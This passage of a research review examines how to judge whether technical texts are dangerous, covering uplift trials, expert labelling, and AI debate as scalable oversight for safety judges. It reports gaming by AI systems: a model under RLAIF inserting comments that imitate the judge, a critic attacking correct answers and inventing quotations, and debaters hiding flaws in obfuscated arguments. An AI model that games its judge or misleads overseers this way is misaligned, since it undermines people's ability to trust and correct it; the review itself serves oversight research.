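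So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the main measure, the data are compatible with a 2.62-fold rise in success, from 6.6% to about 17%. By the formula for danger, a rise of ten percentage points could matter a great deal if the harm were large, so the result doesn't show that the models were safe.

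The result is still surprising, given what the same generation of models could do on paper. METR (2026), in an article by one of the trial's senior authors, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The two trials differed in other ways too, but much of the help probably does not carry over from getting a good answer to getting an experiment to work.

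The participants' records suggest that people with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can spot such mistakes and ask a better question, while a novice may not realize anything is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

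Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped. Anyone who labels a text as dangerous after reading it is in much the same position as the second group, because they are estimating the value of help they have not tried to use.

### Experts' forecasts of the trial

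For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
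| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, made the worst predictions of what beginners would manage. The median biosecurity expert fell between the other two groups. There were so few virologists that these differences are noisy, and they are not statistically significant.

The table also shows that the two groups expected a similar benefit from the models, since the virologists' two medians are ten points apart and the superforecasters' are eight. The virologists' larger error was about the baseline, *p₀*, which they put at more than four times its actual value. Perhaps tasks they do every week had come to seem easy. A virologist judging a single page could make the same mistake and assume that a beginner would fill its gaps as readily as a colleague would.

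### What this means for labels based on reading

The trial tested eight weeks of access to language models, not verdicts on individual pages, so it can't show that any particular label is wrong. It suggests indirectly that reading a text is a better way to judge whether it is accurate and complete than how much it would help a beginner. A "dangerous" label based on expert reading may therefore be right for trained readers but overstate the danger when the reader is a novice. Labels should at least state which kind of reader they apply to.

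Trials are too expensive to replace such labels. The dull velorin text raised success from 2% to 5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that rise would need nearly 600 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Active Site's trial had about an eighth as many per group. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, according to METR. For truly hazardous texts, a trial would also have to use a harmless stand-in, and someone would have to judge how closely it matched the hazardous text.

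Expert labels will therefore remain the usual standard, and their errors affect any oversight test that uses them, including debate benchmarks. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random and debate raises a judge's true accuracy from 70% to 80%, accuracy measured against those labels rises from 64% to 71%. The test understates the gain but still detects it.

Errors that the judge and the experts share do more damage. If both start out believing that an alarming but widely known recipe is dangerous, a debate that corrects the judge will count as a failure in a test scored against expert labels. Such a test can show that a method brings a weak judge closer to the experts, but not that it helps where the experts are wrong, as they seem to be about the baseline.

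### How Anthropic combines expert review with trials

Developers cannot wait for perfect labels before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists automated tests, uplift trials, expert red-teaming and outside assessments as its sources of evidence. It adds that the company may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would probably not change the company's assessment.

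The human evidence in the card for Mythos 5.1 comes mainly from red-teaming. Experts worked with the model and then rated its uplift from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which is a 3 on this scale, and the third gave it 0. The chemists' median would then be 3 and their average 2, a full level lower. The experts in *FUSE* all read the same texts, but these experts each worked through a scenario with the model, so some of their disagreement may come from differences in its answers.

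The red-teamers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This fits what happened to the novices in Active Site's laboratory. It also means that an expert's rating partly reflects the expert's own skill, since an expert may get a good plan out of advice that would mislead a beginner.

In another exercise, five teams each paired a biologist with a specialist in using language models, and designed a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise had no baseline for checking this.

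Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had put more weight on controlled comparisons, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview reports two uplift trials in biology alongside expert red-teaming. In the virology protocol trial, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the group with the strongest version of the model, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. This effect is much larger than the one Hong and colleagues found, though the virology trial used a newer model and a different task.

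An uplift trial can still depend on people judging written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, and Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The random assignment shows whether the model improved the grades, but whether a better grade means a better chance of success still depends on the graders. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, could count living cells. As of July 2025, the institute listed no human uplift trials for the other six developers it reviewed.

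Each verdict on a model also influences the verdict on the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below the threshold for novel weapons, as the card for Mythos 5.1 did three weeks earlier, partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. If the experts misjudged how much those weaknesses matter, both verdicts could be wrong for the same reason.

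## What debate experiments on factual questions have shown

Debate has helped the judge in some experiments on questions with known answers and had no effect in others. The reasons for this difference matter more than the size of the average gain when judging whether technical content is dangerous.

### How a debate works

In most experiments, the judge gets a question with two possible answers, and two copies of a strong model each defend one. The experimenter assigns the answers or lets a model choose its own. The debaters write short arguments for a fixed number of rounds, and from the second round on, each can attack the other's earlier arguments. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. When a developer uses debate for training, the verdict also sets the reward.

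Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer objects to the step that calls a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

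Irving and colleagues' assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell rests on the idea that a wrong answer needs at least one false claim. An opponent who finds that claim can keep the debate on it until the liar concedes or invents something else, which the opponent can attack in turn. This works only if the opponent can find the false claim and the judge can tell that it is false. In the velorin case, a debater might say that step five fails because the solvent boils at 40°C, and the contractor could look up the boiling point. But if the debater says that a compound formed at step five falls apart in damp air, the contractor has no way to check, even though the claim is just as short.

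### Results from 2018 to 2024

In 2018, Irving and colleagues found that debates about handwritten digits helped a judge who saw only a few pixels. In 2022, however, one- and two-round debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. By 2024, model debaters could also help judges who had not read the text, as Kenton and colleagues describe in their review of this work.

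One study tested debate on nine sets of questions. For three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a tool verified their quotations from it. Debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answers there, but it did not beat a judge who read the article. For the other six sets, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it helped the judge little or not at all compared with answering alone.

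Consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline, so Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its answer. The judge believed the consultant about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When one debater chose its answer and another argued against it, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers.

The contractor can read the whole velorin page, so is more like the judges who saw everything. But judging whether a recipe is public resembles the hidden-article experiments, because a debater can quote a library book the contractor has not read, and a librarian can confirm the quotation. Debate should therefore help more with that question than with whether the recipe works. This is an inference from the pattern, not a published result.

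### Five pairings of debater and judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their debates, a proposer and a critic argued for two rounds, and then a weaker judge decided whether the proposer's solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended the solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

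Accuracy would reward a judge who approves everything when most solutions are correct, so they scored judges with a measure called F1, calculated separately for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect":

*F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)*

For the verdict "incorrect", a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects. The final score, *macro-F1*, is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

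The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points out of 100. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
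| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. The result for the larger Qwen pairing depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, consultancy did better and the gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. The gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap for the larger Qwen pairing, so the benefit did not come only from giving the judge more text to read.

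The judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. With a critic, the three successful judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A consultant's defence makes a judge more likely to approve any solution, while a critic can give the judge a concrete reason to reject one, such as an input that makes the program fail. If the same pattern held for judging danger, a critic would mainly stop judges from approving dangerous pages.

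Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. If the same held for verdicts on danger, debates could stop after one critique, which would give debaters fewer chances to reveal something hazardous.

### A critic who knows better than the judge

Debate helped only where the critic, working alone, was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It did not help in the gpt-oss pairing, where the critic was slightly worse than the judge, or in the smaller Qwen pairing, where the critic led by only 0.7 points and the judge had little to gain from it. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's.

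Debate failed in two of the five pairings even though the debater could solve more of the problems than the judge in all five, so a gap in general ability was not enough for debate to succeed. All the debaters were also better at checking solutions than at producing them, scoring 76% to 91% when checking a solution but solving only 60% to 74% of the problems by themselves. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis because five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

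A verdict on danger could meet this condition for the chemistry, because a strong model may well be better than the contractor at telling that the first velorin page works and the page with swapped steps does not. The condition is harder to meet for the baseline, since virologists were less accurate than general forecasters at predicting what beginners could do. A developer could test whether the condition holds by having the critic and the judge label the same pages separately, but would need trustworthy reference labels to score their answers.

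### A judge who checks the critic's claims

The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge worked through the problem in 82% of its reviewed correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% when a critic was added. It tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarise it instead of testing it. The three successful judges checked about as often with a critic as without one, or slightly more often.

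Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The three successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so good checking may just reflect general capability.

The hardest condition to meet when judging danger is that the judge can check the claims. A judge of code can trace the program on the input that the critic names, and a judge of puzzles can try the critic's rule on the example grids. To check the velorin page in the same way, someone would have to make velorin, and the case for forbidding that grows with the danger of the page. The contractor can check whether the quantities add up or whether a shop sells the solvent, but has to take somebody's word for whether step five works, as the two unsuccessful judges often did. Testing a harmless stand-in would not remove the problem, because only a chemist could tell how closely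 it matched.

### People judging unfamiliar science

People can sometimes learn from a debate without checking anything. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), 507 people across five versions of an experiment judged claims about subjects few of them were likely to know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In the basic debate version, 92 people each chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. They were told not to look anything up.

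Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, or from 38 correct answers to 53. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Accuracy before the debate was below the 50% expected from guessing because about half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the false statements fitted those beliefs. In that half, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong. In the other half, it rose from 62% to 70%.

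Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. This result is worrying for anyone who relies on asking one chatbot about a technical page. It is weaker evidence that debate is better, because the two groups' final accuracies differ by only nine points, and a gap that size could easily occur by chance in groups this small.

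When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A developer could combine the judgments of several contractors in the same way, as long as the contractors don't all share a mistaken belief.

One debate, about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, shows how a reader might reach the right answer without expertise. The dishonest debater argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", and the honest one pointed to Concorde. A reader who has heard of Concorde has a good reason to believe the honest debater, but the contractor has no similar knowledge of velorin. The test was also easier than most technical disputes because each question depended on a fact and needed no long chain of reasoning. No domain experts had verified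 the statements.

Model judges gave mixed results in the same research. Without any belief planted in its instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts before the debate began, which left little room for improvement. A small model may be too weak to evaluate the arguments, which would be a problem for safety filters.

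### Weak judges on expert-level questions

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to matching the contractor's expertise gap. They used graduate-level and harder questions, and kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The main judges were two small models that averaged 19.6% accuracy without help.

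After a debate, the judges averaged 49.2% accuracy, about chance for a choice between two answers. They averaged 57.0% when each strong model argued without seeing the other's argument. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. With a stronger judge, debate did somewhat better than this cooperative method, which suggests that debate failed because the weaker judges couldn't follow the expert arguments.

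The cooperative method avoids that problem mainly by leaving the judge little to decide. The judges accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always believing the better of the two models would have averaged 64.6%, slightly more than the method achieved. Jiang and colleagues also assume the models are honest and follow instructions. If both models overestimate what a beginner can do with a page, they would agree that it is dangerous, and the contractor would have no reason to object.

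### Debate as a training method

All these experiments tested verdicts without using them to train the debaters. Training on verdicts adds another risk, *reward hacking*, in which a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with a weaker judge that stayed the same throughout.

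Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned, among other tricks, to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. With a critic that trained alongside it, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely correlated with the truth as before. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the gap:

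*(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45*

Peak accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up as training continued, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

The critic also exploited the judge's weaknesses. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Under the standard instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. A rebuttal round helped in that case, although rebuttals had made no difference in the experiments on finished answers.

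A critic rewarded for convincing the contractor that pages are dangerous would have the same reason to exaggerate. It could misquote a safety manual or invent casualties, and the contractor would have to notice. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in fields without a verifiable answer. The answer key they used for evaluation also let them see their model's accuracy fall, but a similar decline in judgments of danger might go unnoticed.

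### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate has a deeper weakness when arguments are long. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

For example, suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below a certain point and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which, and there is no known fast way to do that. If the debaters keep splitting the range, they will almost always end at a piece that contains no factor, so the dishonest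 debater's final claim will be true.

The same trick works with ordinary claims. The debater argues for a supporting claim that would have about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer were wrong, then repeats the process. After ten such claims, about five are likely to be false, and together they can support almost anything. Judges cannot simply reject long arguments, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step.

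This tactic would suit a dispute about a dangerous procedure. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. A chemist might know from experience that step five of the velorin page works. An opponent who wants the page to pass could reply with sixty claims about solubility and side reactions, one of them false. The chemist would know that something was wrong but might need weeks to find the false claim.

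### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. If one sub-claim in ten is false and neither system knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover then picks a sub-claim, bets that the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down further. In the last round, a person judges one small claim.

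Each round, the prover's score depends on how the estimator's latest probabilities compare with its earlier ones. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of an inconsistency and loses if it guessed wrong, and larger inconsistencies bring larger gains or losses. A prover that cannot locate the flaw in its own argument has no useful prediction to make, so it gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

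The guarantee for honest provers depends on *stability*, which means that small doubts about the sub-claims cause only small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for every ε,

*chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε*

A claim about most papers in a field has a ρ of 4 when two thirds of them support it. An argument that depends on all nine steps of the velorin page has a ρ of 9. If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong up to 18% of the time.

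Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure an average reward of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the depth of the breakdown, if its argument is stable and it knows the answer to every sub-claim. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that can keep the prover's average reward close to zero without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. This holds only when each claim breaks into a few sub-claims, because the computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with their number. At a depth of two, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/64 when ρ is 4 and 1/729 when ρ is 9, which could be hard to detect in noisy training. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem and now defines stability using each sub-claim's overall probability, rather than its probability given the answers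 to other sub-claims.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still gains nothing on average. For a danger verdict, it matters which side has to prove its claim. If the prover says that the velorin page is harmless, the method tends to reject the argument as fragile, and the page stays blocked. If the prover says that the page works, all nine steps have to hold, and the method may reject a true warning and let the page through. A developer using this method would do better to put the burden of proof on the claim of safety, although this would block more harmless chemistry. This is an inference from the theorem, which does not mention danger.

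Independent evidence can make an argument stable. To support the claim that velorin can be made, a critic might cite a published relative of the reaction, a calculation and a laboratory test of a harmless stand-in. The claim would then still have support if one of these turned out to be wrong. The contractor would still have to judge whether the three were independent, since the calculation might use numbers from the same publication.

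In a comment on the article, Beth Barnes argued that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, since it leaves out arguments that need every step to be right. Irving agreed, and acknowledged that the method works only if the estimator knows roughly what the prover knows, because a much stronger prover could hide a flaw. He also accepted that systematic bias in the human judge could break the guarantee. Judges who rate pages by how alarming they look have this kind of bias.

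### When a few checks make verdicts worse

A judge who can check only a few claims, and puts too much weight on the result, may do worse than one who checks nothing.

Suppose an honest debater makes ten true claims, and a dishonest one makes nine true claims and one false one. The contractor checks one random claim from each side in a reference book. The book always contradicts the false claim, but it also seems to contradict a true claim in 10% of checks, perhaps because the debater worded it loosely. The honest debater therefore fails the check 10% of the time and the dishonest one 19%. If only one fails, the contractor sides with the other. Otherwise, the contractor judges by the debate as a whole and is right 90% of the time.

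| What the checks show | How often | Contractor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dishonest debater fails | 17.1% | Always |
| Only the honest debater fails | 8.1% | Never |
| Both pass or both fail | 74.8% | 90% of the time |

The contractor's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. A contractor who started at 60% would improve slightly, to 62%. Checking more claims would help both contractors, because the dishonest debater fails more often over many checks.

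Language-model judges have made this kind of mistake in a small test with questions about invented countries. They were less accurate with a handful of yes-or-no fact checks than with none. Sometimes a check wrongly seemed to contradict the honest debater. At other times it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and the judge then trusted the rest of that debater's case.

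In a dispute about velorin, a debater who wants the page to pass could easily make true but irrelevant claims, such as the solvent's price or the date of a textbook. The contractor can confirm both without learning whether step five works. Barnes and Christiano encountered a similar tactic in their debates, in which every claim was correct but the overall implication was misleading. They changed the rules so that the honest debater could dispute the implication and make the judge decide which answer the agreed facts supported. The contractor may be able to settle that question without any chemistry, because the price of a solvent plainly does not show that a recipe fails.

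## Tests of debate on whether a text is harmful

Two research groups have had AI models debate whether a response is harmful. Debate helped a small model considerably in the first test and made almost no difference in the second. The judge did not know less than the debaters in either test, so the contractor's problem remains untested.

### A critic, a defender and a judge in one small model

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Multi-Agent Judge, a system in which copies of one small model play all the main roles. The best version used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The system first marks obvious refusals as safe. For any other response, it picks five relevant aspects of safety and strips out garbled text. A critic then points to possible violations and proposes a risk level. A defender replies with a more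 innocent reading or counter-evidence and proposes its own level. They stop after a set number of rounds, or sooner if they agree or start repeating themselves, and the judge then scores the response from 1 to 10.

The test set contains 11,100 responses from various models to 100 harmful requests, which were worded in many different ways. Human annotators scored each response on the same scale, where 1 to 4 means safe and 7 to 10 means unsafe.

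Raw agreement with these labels, like raw accuracy, would flatter a judge that calls everything safe. Lin and colleagues therefore used *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose the annotators and the judge each call 30% of the responses harmful, which is roughly the share in this benchmark. If they chose those responses at random, they would agree 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. A judge that agrees with the annotators on 82% of responses has a kappa of (0.82 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.57. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a judge that calls everything safe gets 0.

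| Judge | Kappa | Agreement, if both call 30% harmful | Cost, relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 | 82% | 14% |
| One round of debate | 0.70 | 87% | 32% |
| Two rounds | 0.71 | 88% | 40% |
| Three rounds | 0.73 | 89% | 46% |
| Four rounds | 0.73 | 88% | 48% |
| Five rounds | 0.72 | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.76 | 90% | 100% |

About three quarters of the gain came from the first round. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique was enough to settle most verdicts on code and puzzles. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop after the third round to noise and accumulating errors, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

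Debate also uses more computation, which could explain the improvement by itself. But JailJudge, an earlier system that combines the votes of several agents, cost slightly more on the same model and reached only 0.55, which counts against that explanation. The five chosen aspects of safety mattered much less than the debate itself, since three rounds without them still gave 0.72.

GPT-4o's lead may be slightly inflated. During labelling, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model also scored the responses. If the three scores differed by more than two points, the response went to two more annotators, who didn't see the models' scores. This review could catch a human mistake that GPT-4o disagreed with, but would have missed one that both models shared. The bias is an inference from the procedure, and nobody has measured its size.

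### Arguing from a written policy

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the debaters written safety rules. The system searches OpenAI's usage policies and a five-page summary of a safety standard from MLCommons, an industry consortium, for the three passages closest to the response being judged. A critic and a defender argue from these passages for two rounds. The judge then scores the response from 1 to 3 on both how badly it breaks the rules and its practical threat. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

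The practical score is the part of either system closest to the question about the velorin page. The judge decides whether the harm is feasible, what skills, resources and time it would require, and which critical pieces are missing. A text counts as a high threat if it cuts the effort of causing harm by more than 60%, and as a low threat if it cuts it by less than 30%. The judge also uses a checklist that includes whether the text supplies more than half the knowledge needed and whether its details would be hard to find elsewhere. The defender can argue that the same information is available from legitimate sources.

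These questions overlap with the formula for danger, since barriers affect *p₁* and availability affects *p₀*. But a text can save a reader effort without raising the chance of success. A page that gathers nine velorin steps from three library books might save 80% of the work and leave the chance of success at 2%. The supplier's data sheet with the right drying time might save only one afternoon but raise the chance to 5%. A judge who went by effort would wrongly rate the page as more dangerous than the data sheet.

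The scoring rule would also prevent the system from ever classifying the data sheet as unsafe. The sheet breaks no policy, so it scores 1 on the rules. Even if the judge gave it a 3 for practical threat, the total would be only 4.

The debaters are also supposed to support their case with numbers, such as how many hours of research a text would save. The retrieved passages contain rules but no chemistry, so these numbers must come from the model's memory, and the judge has nothing to check them against. Asking debaters to name the missing pieces of a dangerous procedure also creates a risk that they will supply those pieces.

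### Why debate tied with a single judge

Suleymanov and colleagues tested CourtGuard on 1,785 responses from eight benchmarks. With Meta's Llama-3-70B in every role, CourtGuard had an average accuracy of 0.86, the same as a single copy of the model prompted to reason before its verdict and a panel of copies that voted. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, debate scored slightly higher, at 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the single judge and 0.86 for the panel.

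With Llama-3-70B, debate and the single reasoning judge made different mistakes:

| | Right verdicts | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reasoning judge | 1,518 | 160 | 107 |
| Two rounds of debate | 1,526 | 197 | 62 |

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. In this test, however, the judge passed more harmful responses after a debate than a single judge did without one. If passing a poison recipe is much worse than blocking a homework question, the single judge's errors were preferable.

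The tie suggests that debate may have helped Qwen3-14B in the earlier test mostly by making it think longer about each response. Llama-3-70B scored only 0.63 on these benchmarks with a simpler prompt that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Getting it to reason made a large difference, and debate added nothing to its average accuracy beyond that. This explanation is an inference across two studies with different models and prompts, and JailJudge's poor result on Qwen3-14B counts somewhat against it.

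The benchmarks may also be too easy to show that one method is better than another. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier that gives its verdict without reasoning did about as well on content moderation as a far larger reasoning model. The paper suggests that either current benchmarks are not hard enough to reward reasoning, or nobody has established that moderation needs it. If the benchmarks are too easy, a tie on them is weak evidence that the two methods would judge a page of advanced chemistry equally well.

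Access to the policy passages seems to improve accuracy a little. Without them, debates between copies of Llama-3-70B were one to four points less accurate on three of the benchmarks. But a judge can read a policy without a debate. On another 850 responses, which three annotators labelled using the MLCommons standard, a model that reads a policy and gives its verdict in a single pass was right 91.9% of the time, while CourtGuard's four versions scored between 89.2% and 91.8%. JailJudge also reached 91.9% on gpt-oss-20b, without any policy text.

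### What the two tests measure

In both tests the critic, the defender and the judge are the same model, so the critic knows nothing the judge doesn't, although it may point out something the judge would have overlooked. The previous experiments suggested that debate helps when the critic alone is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which was not the case in either test. A model with a chemist's knowledge could tell a contractor much more than these critics could tell their judges, but the contractor would find its arguments much harder to check.

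The labels come from people applying a general rubric. Lin and colleagues told their annotators to ignore style and ask whether a response would materially help someone cause harm, which is the right question. But they say the authors did the labelling internally, and they mention no experts in chemistry, biology or any other field. An annotator who doesn't know chemistry would probably give both velorin pages a 9 or 10, because both look detailed and complete. If the defender then proved that the page with swapped steps makes brown water, and the judge passed it, the benchmark would count the judge's correct verdict as a mistake.

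Most of the items can be judged without an expert. The benchmarks cover matters such as defamation, fraud, harassment and privacy, where the difficulty is working out what the user wants or what the policy forbids. In one example, a response recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The benchmark labels it "safe", but Suleymanov and colleagues argue that it should be "unsafe" because the policy forbids harmful false information. A layperson could decide that using the policy and common sense.

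A lawyer reviewed CourtGuard's verdicts and reasoning on 33 cases about privacy and copyright, and agreed in 31 of them (93.9%). This is the only check by a domain expert in either study. The lawyer read the system's reasoning before agreeing or disagreeing, so a persuasive explanation may have influenced some of those answers.

A third project, *BARRED* (2026), trains filters for custom policies by having model agents debate whether an example meets a written criterion. One agent leans towards catching every violation and another towards strictness. The debate is again about applying a rule, and the agents do not differ in expertise.

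The three projects show that debate can structure a judgement about harm by making a model consider both sides, but none shows that debate can convey specialist knowledge to a judge who lacks it.

An argument can also change a verdict on harm without improving it. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine leading models judge texts on 14 tasks, several of them about safety. When another model argued against a judge's first verdict over ten turns, the judge changed it 62% to 91% of the time, and almost always became less accurate overall. Some of the lost accuracy follows from the design, because the persuader always opposed the first verdict and so argued for the wrong answer whenever the judge had started out right. The researchers also picked items on which judges were likely to be unsure. Still, any test of debate about whether a text is dangerous needs to record which way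 the verdicts changed and how a one-sided argument would have changed them.

### The closest study so far

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study of 507 people judging unfamiliar science, comes closest to the contractor's situation because its debaters knew much more about the subject than its human judges did. One of its topics was mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and one claim about it concerned whether scientists have safety concerns. But that is a matter of record, and the judges did not have to read a technical text and decide what a reader could do with it.

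The study tested whether a lesson from one debate carries over by having another group of participants read a debate about one claim and then judge a different claim on the same topic. They were right 51% of the time before the debate and 58% after it, a result not clearly better than guessing. A contractor who learns from a debate that one velorin page is dangerous may therefore be little better at judging the next page.

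### The sandwiching design

An experiment on the expertise gap could use the sandwiching design, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) as a way to help people less capable than a model reproduce the judgments of people more capable than it. In the comments below the article, she agreed that the experts and any data from them should be kept out of training entirely. Otherwise the method could rely on the expertise it is supposed to replace.

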